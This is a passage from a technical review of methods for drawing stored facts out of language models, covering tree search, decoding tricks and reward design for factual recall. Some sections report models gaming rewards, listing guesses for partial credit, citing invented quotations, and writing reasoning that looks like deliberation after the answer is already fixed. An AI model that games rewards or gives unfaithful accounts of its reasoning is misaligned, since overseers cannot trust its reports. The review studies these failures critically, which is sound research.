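Most importantly, the audit is correlational. The researchers did not insert false facts into otherwise accurate traces to see whether the answers changed. A model that confuses two people at the start of a trace may then state a false fact and give a wrong answer, even if the false fact itself has no effect on the answer.

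False facts can still be useful warning signs. Gekhman and colleagues used their existing samples to estimate the accuracy of a system that drew its answer only from certain kinds of trace:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

About two-thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified, and half on EntityQuestions, came from keeping traces that stated any facts. The simulation left out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions because they lacked a required kind of trace. A real system would have to answer such questions. It would also need web search to check the facts, and could use the same search to look up the answer.

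Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the same signal in training, by rewarding intermediate steps that are factually supported. Training on the signal would be riskier than using it to select traces. Selection can work even if false facts accompany wrong answers without causing them, but a model trained this way might learn to list true facts that don't help recall.

### Useful paths and valid arguments

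These results suggest that a search over reasoning paths could discard useful ones if it kept only those that are logically valid. Meaningless filler and a bare list of kings can both lead to a correct answer, although neither is an argument for it. Ma and Hewitt similarly describe the right reasoning for recall as whatever elicits the memory, whether or not it is deductive or understandable to people.

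Even in mathematics, where answers must be derived, models can reach correct answers through invalid traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace, even though the models had trained only on valid ones. A model trained on slightly scrambled traces never produced a valid trace but scored 60.1% on these problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces.

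The content of the traces still mattered. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of questions correctly at difficulty levels seen in training, mostly by solving the short ones. On harder problems, they did little better than a program that always answers zero. Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may still compute soundly internally when its written trace is invalid.

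A trace can also be readable and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They trained a classifier to predict the model's final choice from its hidden states partway through a trace. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and had a separate language model judge whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

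On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam whose questions mostly require recall, the first two methods could often predict the final choice long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text and from its hidden states at nearly the same pace. On one recall question, about the term "New World Order", the classifier's confidence was over 90% from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the classifier's confidence did not change.

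Such text is common in other models too. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven benchmarks. They found that an internal measure of commitment to an answer matched the answer's appearance in the text on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model had already committed to an answer internally, but its text still read as deliberation.

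Traces can still help with recall. A multiple-choice question displays the correct answer among its options, and the models seem to have had many of the MMLU answers from the start. The gains in *Thinking to Recall*, however, come from open questions on which direct answers often fail. Boppana and colleagues found that shifts such as backtracking or reconsidering were about twice as frequent per step in DeepSeek-R1's less confident MMLU traces as in its consistently confident ones. Some of the visible deliberation therefore does reflect uncertainty inside the model.

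Branches that start after the model has settled on an answer tend to end in that same answer, even when their text looks different, so a search is more likely to find other answers if it branches earlier. Reading a trace is a poor way to find the steps where a new branch could change the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead measures a step's effect by sampling 50 continuations from that point and counting how many reach the same final answer. If that share changes sharply from one step to the next, the added text has affected the answer, whether or not it looks important to a reader.

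## Searching over reasoning paths

Search procedures differ in where they start new branches, how they decide which branches to continue, and how they choose the final answer. The simplest procedures generate whole paths and compare only the results. More structured procedures also score unfinished paths and use more computation on the promising ones. For factual questions, scoring is the hard part because an unfinished path gives little indication of whether it will end in the right name or date.

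### Independent sampling

In independent sampling, the model writes several complete reasoning paths for the same question, starting each from the beginning. Nothing scores the paths while the model is writing them. To get one answer, the system can take a vote among the finished paths or use best-of-N, in which a separate model scores every path and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

A computer can generate independent paths in parallel, and a mistake in one cannot spread to the others. But this method wastes computation. In the lighthouse example, three samples in ten confuse the port with another of the same name, and the model still writes each of them out to the end. It also starts every path from scratch, even when an earlier one began well.

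Sampling also favors the model's usual openings. If a model nearly always begins with a direct answer, ten samples may all be direct answers with no reasoning.

### Branching at the first token

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) introduced an early method called chain-of-thought (CoT) decoding. The model receives a question with no instruction to reason. CoT-decoding takes the ten most probable first tokens, starts one reasoning path with each, and continues every path greedily. It then scores the finished paths by the model's confidence in the final answer.

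One of their questions was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. These are some of the paths from Google's PaLM-2 Large:

| Rank of first token | What the model wrote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Born in an odd year | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year | 0.949 |
| 8 | Born in 1964, an even year | 0.978 |

The model had stored the birth year, but on the greedy path it answered without first writing the year down. The confidence score separates the two kinds of path:

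Δ = (1/|A|) · Σ_t (p₁ − p₂)

A is the final answer and |A| is its length in tokens. At each answer token t, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Δ is the average of p₁ − p₂ over the answer's tokens. For example, suppose an answer has two tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are 0.97 and 0.02 for the first token and 0.90 and 0.05 for the second. Then Δ is (0.95 + 0.85) / 2, or 0.90.

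On even-or-odd questions about 100 celebrities, greedy decoding scored 57% and CoT-decoding scored 95%. Ranking the ten paths by their overall probability scored 55%, so the extra branches did not help without a score that could pick out the good ones. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the open-weight model Mistral-7B scored 9.9% with greedy decoding, 12.9% with a vote over ten independent samples, and 25.1% with CoT-decoding.

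These tasks suit the method because each has an intermediate result to write down, unlike a single-hop question such as when Cage was born. The score measures the model's confidence, not whether its answer is correct, so a model that was confident in the wrong year, such as 1965, could score just as well. Models trained to reason already write out their reasoning under greedy decoding, so they probably gain less from a different first token.

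### Backtracking to points of low confidence

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions with free-form answers in *GCoT-Decoding*. They found that the highest-ranked first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same mistake, so their method spreads its ten starting tokens over the Fibonacci ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89. When they asked a model what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War have in common, the paths from ranks 1, 2 and 3 all led to some version of "diplomatic initiatives". The path from rank 8 led to the correct answer, historical wars.

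GCoT-decoding can also branch later in a path. It looks for the first token, from the third onward, that has a probability below 0.2 and is less probable than its neighbors. It then goes back one token, tries two candidates there, and completes each greedily. In one example, a path was leading to the wrong football position, "defensive end", but a branch just before the first such token reached the correct answer, "linebacker".

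The method scores each answer by multiplying its confidence gap by a factor that grows with the length of the trace. It then groups answers with similar meanings, adds up the scores in each group, and returns an answer from the group with the highest total. Grouping helps with paraphrases, but it could be risky for recall because the program that compares answers may rate two different years, or two people with the same surname, as similar.

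Luo and colleagues tested backtracking with Gemma-7B on SQuAD, a reading test that supplies a passage. Backtracking triggered on 28% of questions and corrected a wrong greedy answer in 36.5% of those cases, or about 10% of all questions. But the share of responses containing the reference answer rose from 52.7% to just 54.6%. The other paths probably already contained many of the same answers, and backtracking may also have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Backtracking from random points corrected 18.1% of cases but lowered the overall score to 52.0%.

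In the paper's closest test to closed-book recall, models had to name the category that a set of items belongs to, without a passage to consult. The full GCoT-decoding method raised the score from 16.8% to 24.6% for Gemma-7B, but only from 29.0% to 30.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. CoT-decoding remained better on some tasks with fixed answers. On one set of arithmetic problems, Gemma-7B scored 43.8% with CoT-decoding and 22.8% with GCoT-decoding.

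### Monte Carlo tree search

The methods so far decide where to branch by a fixed rule. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which researchers first developed for the board game Go, uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to look next. Its tree starts from a root that contains only the question. Every other node is a partial trace, and each of its children adds one more step, such as a sentence. The search repeats four phases:

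1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves from node to node, each time choosing the child with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps, and each becomes a new child.
3. Simulation: the search estimates how good a new node is, often by having the model complete the path and scoring the result. One such completion is a rollout. Some systems use a trained scoring model instead.
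4. Backpropagation: the search adds the result to the running average of every node on the way back to the root.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes the aim as a balance between exploration, which tries new options, and exploitation, which returns to options known to be good. The usual selection rule, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, expresses this balance as a sum:

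selection score = Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Q is the child's average result so far, N is the number of visits to its parent, and n is the number of visits to the child. The second term is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the search has visited a node ten times, c is 1, and the node has three children:

| Child | Average result (Q) | Visits (n) | Bonus | Selection score |
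|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

The search selects and expands C, although A has the best average, because an average from a single visit is unreliable. If the next rollout through C scores 0, C's average falls to 0.25 and its selection score to about 1.34, which is still the highest. After a second 0, C's selection score is about 1.08, and the search moves to B at 1.31. If c were 0, the search would have stayed with A.

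When the budget runs out, the search can return the answer it scored highest, follow the most visited branches, or take a vote over the finished paths.

The search depends on the results it averages. In Go, a simulated game ends in a win or a loss. On mathematics problems, many systems use scores that ultimately come from known correct answers. A search for an unknown fact has no such result, so it needs a substitute.

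### Searching over sub-questions

Agreement among a model's own answers can serve as that substitute. Acuna, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Socratic-MCTS* to draw hidden knowledge out of models not trained in long reasoning. They tested the method only on vision-language models, which take an image and a text question.

In Socratic-MCTS, each step in the tree is a sub-question and its answer. For the lighthouse, a sub-question might be which engineers worked on that stretch of coast. The model proposes up to six sub-questions at the first level and three at each later one. It answers each sub-question using only the image and that sub-question, so that an earlier mistake cannot influence the answer.

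To score a node without a reference answer, the search joins the sub-questions and answers on its path into one trace, with linking phrases such as "First, I need to consider". It then adds each of eight closing phrases to the trace separately, and the model completes each version with a final answer. These rollouts take little compute because the model writes only a few new tokens. The search takes a weighted vote over the eight answers and gives no weight to a response that reaches the length limit without answering. The published formula returns the winning answer rather than a score, so the score passed back up the tree is presumably that answer's share of the vote.

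Selection uses the rule above with c set to 1.4. A node can also have a child that ends the search with the current answer, and this child gets no exploration bonus. If the model's confidence in its direct answer is above 0.9, the method skips the search.

Acuna and colleagues applied the method to InternVL2.5-78B, an open-weight model. They ran 40 rounds of search per question on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with ten options each, and 20 rounds on two other benchmarks:

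| Benchmark | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Socratic-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, overall | 51.7% | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| MMMU-Pro, liberal arts | 53.8% | 54.4% | 62.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, other subjects | 50.7% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| MMStar | 69.2% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| MathVista (multiple choice) | 74.0% | 76.3% | 78.2% |

The search produced a large gain in liberal arts (here including history, music, geography and economics), as one would expect if it brings out stored facts. In the remaining subjects, mostly science and engineering, the search did slightly worse than answering directly. A prompt that broke questions into parts without searching scored only 28.0% on MMMU-Pro, so decomposition alone cannot explain the gains.

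The evidence for hidden knowledge is indirect. The correct answer is shown among the options, and the search may have helped the model interpret the image more than recall facts. Each result comes from a single run, and the gain on MMStar is fewer than 30 of its 1,500 questions. The search also used far more computation than the method it was compared with, since forty rounds with eight endings each can require 320 short completions per question, in addition to the sub-questions. Acuna and colleagues acknowledge that a simple majority vote over many samples may be more practical, but they do not report results for one.

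High agreement can also be misleading. Researchers have observed that these models are often overconfident and ignore the reasoning placed before the answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer after every trace, all eight rollouts agree and the search scores the node highly.

### Searching for consistent beliefs

*Maieutic Prompting*, by Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), is an earlier method that checks whether a model's statements are consistent with each other. It takes a statement, such as "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", and asks the model to explain why it is true and, separately, why it is false. One explanation for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The method then treats each explanation as a new statement and asks for reasons for and against it, which produces a tree of at most 18 explanations.

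A branch stops when it reaches a statement on which the model is consistent, meaning that it judges the statement true and its negation false, or the reverse. The method discards branches that never reach one. It then gives the model's belief in a statement E a weight:

belief = (p(True|E) − p(True|not E)) / (p(True|E) + p(True|not E))

If the model called "Kirk is in Star Trek" true with probability 0.9 and its negation true with probability 0.1, the belief would be 0.8. The link between an explanation and the statement it supports or opposes has a second kind of weight, which is high if the model is much more likely to write that explanation for one verdict than for the other.

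Finally, a standard program (a weighted MAX-SAT solver) finds the combination of true and false labels that satisfies the greatest total weight. Suppose the tree has two explanations, with these invented weights:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| Kirk is in Star Trek | 0.8 |
| If Kirk is in Star Trek, the original statement is false | 0.8 |
| Kirk fights Darth Vader | 0.2 |
| If Kirk fights Darth Vader, the original statement is true | 0.6 |

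If the original statement is false, the best labeling marks the fight with Vader as false and satisfies the other three constraints, for a total of 2.2. If the statement is true, the best possible total is 1.6. The method therefore answers "false", even though the model produced an argument for each side.

Jung and colleagues tested this on GPT-3. On CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims about well-known entities, accuracy was 60.3% with a standard prompt, 70.5% with a vote over sampled explanations and 85.2% with maieutic prompting. The vote used more explanations than the tree could hold, so maieutic prompting's advantage over it did not come from generating more of them. For these main results, a separate model classified how the statements related to each other, and its outputs replaced the second kind of weight. That model was trained on labeled examples of entailment and contradiction,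 so the full system relied partly on supervision.

The approach can only evaluate statements it is given, so it cannot produce a name that nobody has proposed. Consistency also does not guarantee truth, because a model can rate a false statement as true along with other statements that support it.

### Listing facts without a search

A fixed procedure can also make a model state relevant facts before it answers. *SocraticAgent* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a model list the concepts a question involves and explain each one. The model criticizes and revises the list and the explanations until it accepts them or reaches a limit. It then answers with the explanations in its prompt. The procedure has no competing branches to score against each other.

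Yan and colleagues built the method to close a gap they had measured on three sets of common-sense questions. They report that models possess 90 to 97% of the facts needed but use only 57 to 64% of them. They measured possession by taking facts from reference explanations, asking the model to define each one in the context of the question, and having a judge model compare the results. They measured use by having the model reason step by step as usual and counting how many of the same facts appeared in its response.

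The two measures are hard to compare. The possession test tells the model which concept to explain, while a model reasoning through a question must find the concept itself. The measure of use counts only facts that the model writes down, and a correct response may not need to state them all. Even when the researchers put every reference fact in the prompt, models wrote down only 68 to 74% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, supplying the facts raised the share from 62.5% to 71.7%, compared with 92.8% in the possession test. Removing the need for recall therefore closed only about nine of the 30 points between the two measures. The judge model also accepted 15 of 62 answers that humans had marked wrong, which may have inflated the possession figures.

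The gains in accuracy are clearer. Averaged over the three benchmarks, SocraticAgent raised Llama-3.1-8B from 65.9% to 76.8% and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 75.1% to 78.5%. But Gemini's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 79.9% to 75.1%. A model that writes down a misconception and must then rely on it could do worse than one that answers directly, although the study did not test this explanation. The comparison also does not control for compute, since SocraticAgent calls the model several times for each concept and the baseline calls it once.

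### Search and sampling at equal budgets

A fair test lets each method generate the same amount of text. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) ran such a test on mathematics problems in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*. They compared repeated sampling, ordinary MCTS and their own budget-guided MCTS, using the same reward model to score paths in each. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH500 benchmark.

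| Model | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| | MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sampling | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| | MCTS | 61.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated sampling | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
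| | MCTS | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| | Budget-guided MCTS | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in seven of the nine comparisons. It beat sampling only with the largest model and at least 20,000 tokens. One reason is that it keeps opening new branches when too few tokens remain to finish them.

Budget-guided MCTS multiplies the exploration bonus by the remaining share of the budget. In the worked example above, with a tenth of the budget left and the method's other terms ignored, the three selection scores would be 0.66, 0.49 and 0.65. The search would choose A, which has the best average, instead of C. The method also favors deeper nodes as the budget runs down, so that it finishes the paths it has begun. It beat repeated sampling in seven of the nine comparisons, usually by a few percentage points, and tied in one.

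A search can produce many more correct answers while solving only a few more problems. On 60 harder competition problems with a budget of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B produced about 48 correct answers with repeated sampling and 414 with budget-guided MCTS. Accuracy rose only from 5.6% to 10.6%, or from about three problems to six, so most of the extra correct answers must have been repeats on the same few problems. For eliciting knowledge, the number of different questions a search can answer matters more than how often it answers each one.

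On physics questions, the advantage of tree search was much larger. With 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 35.6% with ordinary MCTS and 24.2% with repeated sampling. But in the physics experiment, Miyamoto and colleagues scored each unfinished path by completing it five times and checking the results against the reference answer, so the correct answer guided the search. According to their published algorithm, the tokens in those completions also did not count toward the 30,000.

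The mathematics results have a similar gap in their accounting, because the budget covers only the text that the main model writes and leaves out the reward model's work. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, propose reporting both. They approximate the cost of a question as

cost ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

P is a model's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. "Policy" refers to the model that answers, "eval" refers to the model that scores, and C_verify is the compute used for other checks, such as running a program. If an 8-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter scorer each processed 10,000 tokens, scoring would account for nearly half the total compute. A comparison that counted only the first model's output would leave out the compute used for scoring.

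None of these tests used closed-book factual questions. Qwen3-32B also ran with its reasoning mode off because that mode used so much of the budget. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that already try alternatives and backtrack within a single long trace.

### When a larger budget does not help

More computation can make a tree search less accurate. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested a version of MCTS modeled on the game-playing system AlphaZero, using the older model Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 56.7% with 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem, but 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Best-of-N reached 53.4% with only 3,500 tokens.

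In the failed problems, they found that the search kept returning to a few branches and neglected the rest. The final choice favored the most visited branch, so the effect of an early scoring mistake grew with the budget. Their alternative, sequential halving, spreads the simulations across more branches. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, it first gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two each, and the better two of those get four each. This version improved as the budget grew and reached 58.4%.

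The advantage of search also depends on the task. On Game24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, the AlphaZero-style search scored 84.3% with 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, while best-of-N scored 54.1% with 2,500. Game24 has short steps, and a bad one can make the puzzle unsolvable, so abandoning a bad path early helps. Recalling a single name rarely involves such steps, so search may help less there.

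In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tree search under budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and found that they had opposite problems. One method, based on MCTS, needed many attempts before its averages became useful. With Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no complete answer on 74% of the MATH500 problems at 3,000 tokens and on 31% at 10,000.

The other method saves tokens by merging branches that seem to mean the same thing. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, it reached an answer on 67% of the same problems. However high the limit, it used only about 2,000 tokens on average, because merging had permanently removed the alternatives and left no branches to expand. On GSM8K with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems. Merging could be especially harmful in a search for facts, since two sentences that differ only in a name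 may look like duplicates.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* concludes that tree search works best when a system can reliably check final answers, as in mathematics and programming. It lists three situations in which search is a poor choice: the scores only weakly predict correctness, the questions are easy or need few steps, or scoring consumes most of the computation. Many closed-book questions fit the first two because they have no reliable check and need few steps.

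### Paths that a search cannot reach

A search can only reach text that the model generates or that the procedure forces the model to start with. If the correct path has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 independent samples have about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Tree search can improve these odds if the path divides into steps and correct steps score higher than the others. Suppose a path has three steps, each with a 1% chance of following the one before. The whole path has a probability of one in a million, but a search that identified each correct step could find it after about 100 attempts per step, or 300 in all. The search loses this advantage if a correct first step scores no higher than the others. A fact that depends on one improbable name may have no intermediate step to score.

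Methods that choose tokens by rank can follow some paths that the model would almost never sample. CoT-decoding follows the tenth most probable first token, however low its probability, and GCoT-decoding reaches the 89th. But the method must then recognize the right path among the wrong ones, and Sok and colleagues' search over first characters fell short at this step.

A search over reasoning traces may still find an answer that is missing from 1,000 samples drawn without reasoning, like those in *Inside-Out*. In the notation of the sum over traces, p(y|x,c) may be close to zero when c is empty but large for some other c. Search can help if the model has a reasonable chance of writing that trace. If p(y|x,c) is practically zero after every trace the search can reach, a larger search budget will not produce the answer.

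## Computing a reward from the correct answer

A search needs a reliable way to recognize the paths that end correctly. A training set records the correct answer to each question, so a program can compute a numerical score for each path by comparing its final answer with the correct one. This score, called an outcome reward, applies to the whole path but depends only on its final answer. A search can use the reward to choose between branches. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's weights so that paths with high rewards become more probable.

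People can write the same name or date in many ways, which makes it harder to compare a model's answer with the correct one. The choice of comparison rule also matters because a model may learn to raise its reward without recalling more facts.

### Matching text

The simplest rule compares the text of the two answers. Ma and Hewitt used one to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA:

reward = answer score − 0.1 if the format is wrong

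The answer score is 1.0 if the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer, 0.5 if the reference answer appears inside a longer answer, and 0 otherwise. The format is correct if the model puts its final answer between special tags. A wrong answer without the tags gets a reward of −0.1.

Containment counts only when the model's answer contains the reference answer. If the reference is "Darwin", the answer "Charles Darwin" earns 0.5. If the reference is "Charles Darwin", the answer "Darwin" earns nothing unless the dataset also lists the surname as acceptable.

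Giving partial credit to any response that contains the correct answer also encourages listing guesses. Suppose three engineers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the designer of the lighthouse. Naming only the first earns 1.0 with probability 0.4, or 0.40 on average. Naming all three earns 0.5 with probability 0.9, or 0.45 on average. A list has a higher average reward than the best single guess whenever the combined probability of its names is more than twice the probability of that guess.

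Ma and Hewitt raise this danger when they describe their evaluation, in which they had another model extract a single answer from the text before checking whether that answer contained the reference answer. Their published reward formula does not include this extraction step. Even so, their model does not seem to have learned to list guesses, because its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 percentage points in training, and lists would have lowered that score.

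### Using a judge model

Exact matching gives a reward of zero to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer, just as it does to a wrong answer. *Beyond Reasoning* measured how much this matters in training. The researchers trained three models to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, without a reasoning trace. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One version of the training used exact matching to grade answers, and the other used the judge model Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

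| Model | Before training | Trained with exact match | Trained with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15% | 32.12% | 46.39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79% | 24.15% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 25.12% | 34.12% |

The researchers attribute the difference to sparse rewards. Their training algorithm samples five answers to each question and compares their rewards, so it learns nothing when all five earn zero. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct, but only 5% match the reference answer exactly. A group of five would contain at least one rewarded answer 83% of the time with a perfect judge, but only 23% of the time with exact matching. Ma and Hewitt's partial credit for containment may have helped them avoid this problem.

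The same judge gave the rewards and graded the test answers, so the gains could partly reflect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. To check for this, the researchers compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 200 answers, half from before training and half from after. The judge agreed with the human labels on 92% of the answers, and agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after. It should have fallen if the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge also accepted none of the 80 answers that people had marked wrong, although with a sample of that size, the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be nearly 4%.

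All of the judge's mistakes were rejections of correct answers, and these became rarer after training:

| Answers marked correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 56 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| By the judge | 45 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

In this sample, accuracy rose by 14 points according to the judge but only 8 according to people. The sample is small, so the difference could be due to chance. But the researchers note that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. Some of the gain in the main results may come from clearer answers rather than better recall.

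### Judging without the reference answer

A judge that has the reference answer only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Without it, the judge has to recall the answer or work it out. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this is. Its 1,000 questions cover mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and each has one correct and one wrong response, so random guessing would score 50%. At least two people checked each response. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 12 judges that the paper tested with and without the reference answer.

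| Judge | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.35% | 77.30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 62.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 55.35% |

Eleven of the 12 judges lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, scored below 50% both times. The error rate of Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in *Beyond Reasoning*, roughly tripled. The loss could be larger on factual questions, because a judge can check some mathematics by redoing it but cannot derive an obscure date.

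Some responses are difficult to grade even with the reference answer. Yan and colleagues also collected 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had disagreed. Qwen2.5-72B graded 62.4% of them correctly. Rejecting every response would have scored 70.9%, because 709 were wrong. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the five judges, so the test contains a disproportionate share of responses that it finds difficult. But the researchers observed that larger models tended to accept wrong answers, the opposite of the mistakes in the *Beyond Reasoning* check. A judge that never accepts a wrong answer in one small sample may still do so on other kinds of question.

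Text matching is a poor substitute for a judge on free-text answers. On the main benchmark, a rule-based checker designed for mathematics scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on free text, about the same as guessing. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% on free text, its lowest score for any answer type.

### The likelihood of the reference answer

A likelihood reward needs no judge. The program places the reference answer after the trace and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. In the notation of the sum over traces, with y* for the reference answer, the reward is

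reward = log p(y*|x,c)

If the reference answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, its total probability is 0.4 and the reward is about −0.92. The closer the reward is to zero, the better the trace.

This reward can distinguish between two traces that usually lead to wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1% after one trace and 1% after the other. If the model wrote eight answers after the better trace, all eight would be wrong about 92% of the time, and exact matching would give them all zero. The likelihood reward is higher for the better trace without the model having to sample a correct answer.

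Using the logarithm also changes which traces training favors. Suppose a model writes two traces equally often, and one gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.001. The average probability is about 0.45, but the average logarithm is about −3.5. If both traces gave the correct answer a probability of 0.3, the model would be correct less often, but the average logarithm would be higher, at about −1.2. The logarithm therefore heavily penalizes traces that make the correct answer very unlikely, even if other traces make it very likely.

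*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining the token probabilities. It describes the earlier methods VeriFree, which multiplies the probabilities, and RLPR, which averages them. Its own versions include a geometric mean and a weighted sum that gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict without a reasoning trace.

Suppose the reference answer has five tokens. Four are easy to predict, with a probability of 0.99 each, and the fifth contains the fact. A useful reasoning trace raises the fifth token's probability from 0.05 to 0.50.

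| Way of combining the probabilities | Without a trace | After the useful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.048 | 0.480 |
| Logarithm of the product | −3.04 | −0.73 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Sum, with each token divided by its probability without a trace | 5 | 14 |

The average changes least in relative terms because most of it comes from the easy tokens. A trace can therefore earn a high average without helping the model recall the fact. When Wang and colleagues trained models with an averaged reward, the traces became short and repetitive. But their reference answers averaged about 416 tokens, compared with about 13 in RLPR's original training data. The problem should be smaller for names and dates, which have fewer easy tokens.

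Their method also subtracts the score that the reference answer would get after an empty trace, and sets any negative result to zero. A trace therefore earns credit only if the reference answer scores higher after it than after no reasoning.

One example question is when Louis Braille died. The reference answer is 1852, and the table gives its probability under four of the compared models.

| Training method | What the trace contains | Probability of "1852" |
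|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No trace | 30.8% |
| Average | "March 6, 1852" | 3.8% |
| Geometric mean | Says that Braille died in 1852, aged 43 | 13.5% |
| Weighted sum | Gives January 6, 1852, with a supposed Wikipedia quotation | 50.4% |

Wang and colleagues present the rise from 30.8% to 50.4% as evidence that reasoning can make a model more confident in the correct answer. But the two figures come from separately trained models, so the trace may not explain the whole difference. The other two traces also contain the correct year, yet "1852" is less likely after them than with no trace. After the trace with "March 6, 1852", the model may have given more probability to a full date. A likelihood reward doesn't need a judge, but like exact matching, it favors the dataset's wording.

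A more basic weakness is that a trace scores well if it makes the reference answer likely, even if its content is false. The trace that mentions Wikipedia gives the correct date, but the model did not look anything up. An invented quotation or a false account of Braille's life could score just as well. Text matching and judges that see only the final answer have the same weakness.

The likelihood reward can also make it hard to tell whether training elicited a fact or taught it. In Wang and colleagues' method, each training update makes high-scoring traces more probable and also directly trains the model to predict the reference answer after the trace. This direct training can teach the model an answer it never stored. With a text-matching or judge reward, the model has to produce the correct answer itself before training can reinforce it.

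Their evidence for better recall is also weak. Their versions often produced large gains in mathematics, but they beat ordinary fine-tuning in only two of nine comparisons on PopQA, the benchmark in their study closest to factual recall.

### Rewarding statements that help another model

An earlier paper, *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022), trained one model to write statements that would help another model, whose weights stayed fixed, answer multiple-choice questions.

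The reward depends on the margin M, which is the answering model's score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong option. M is positive when the model would choose correctly. The formula compares M with and without the statement:

reward = ½ · [tanh(M with statement) − tanh(M without statement)]

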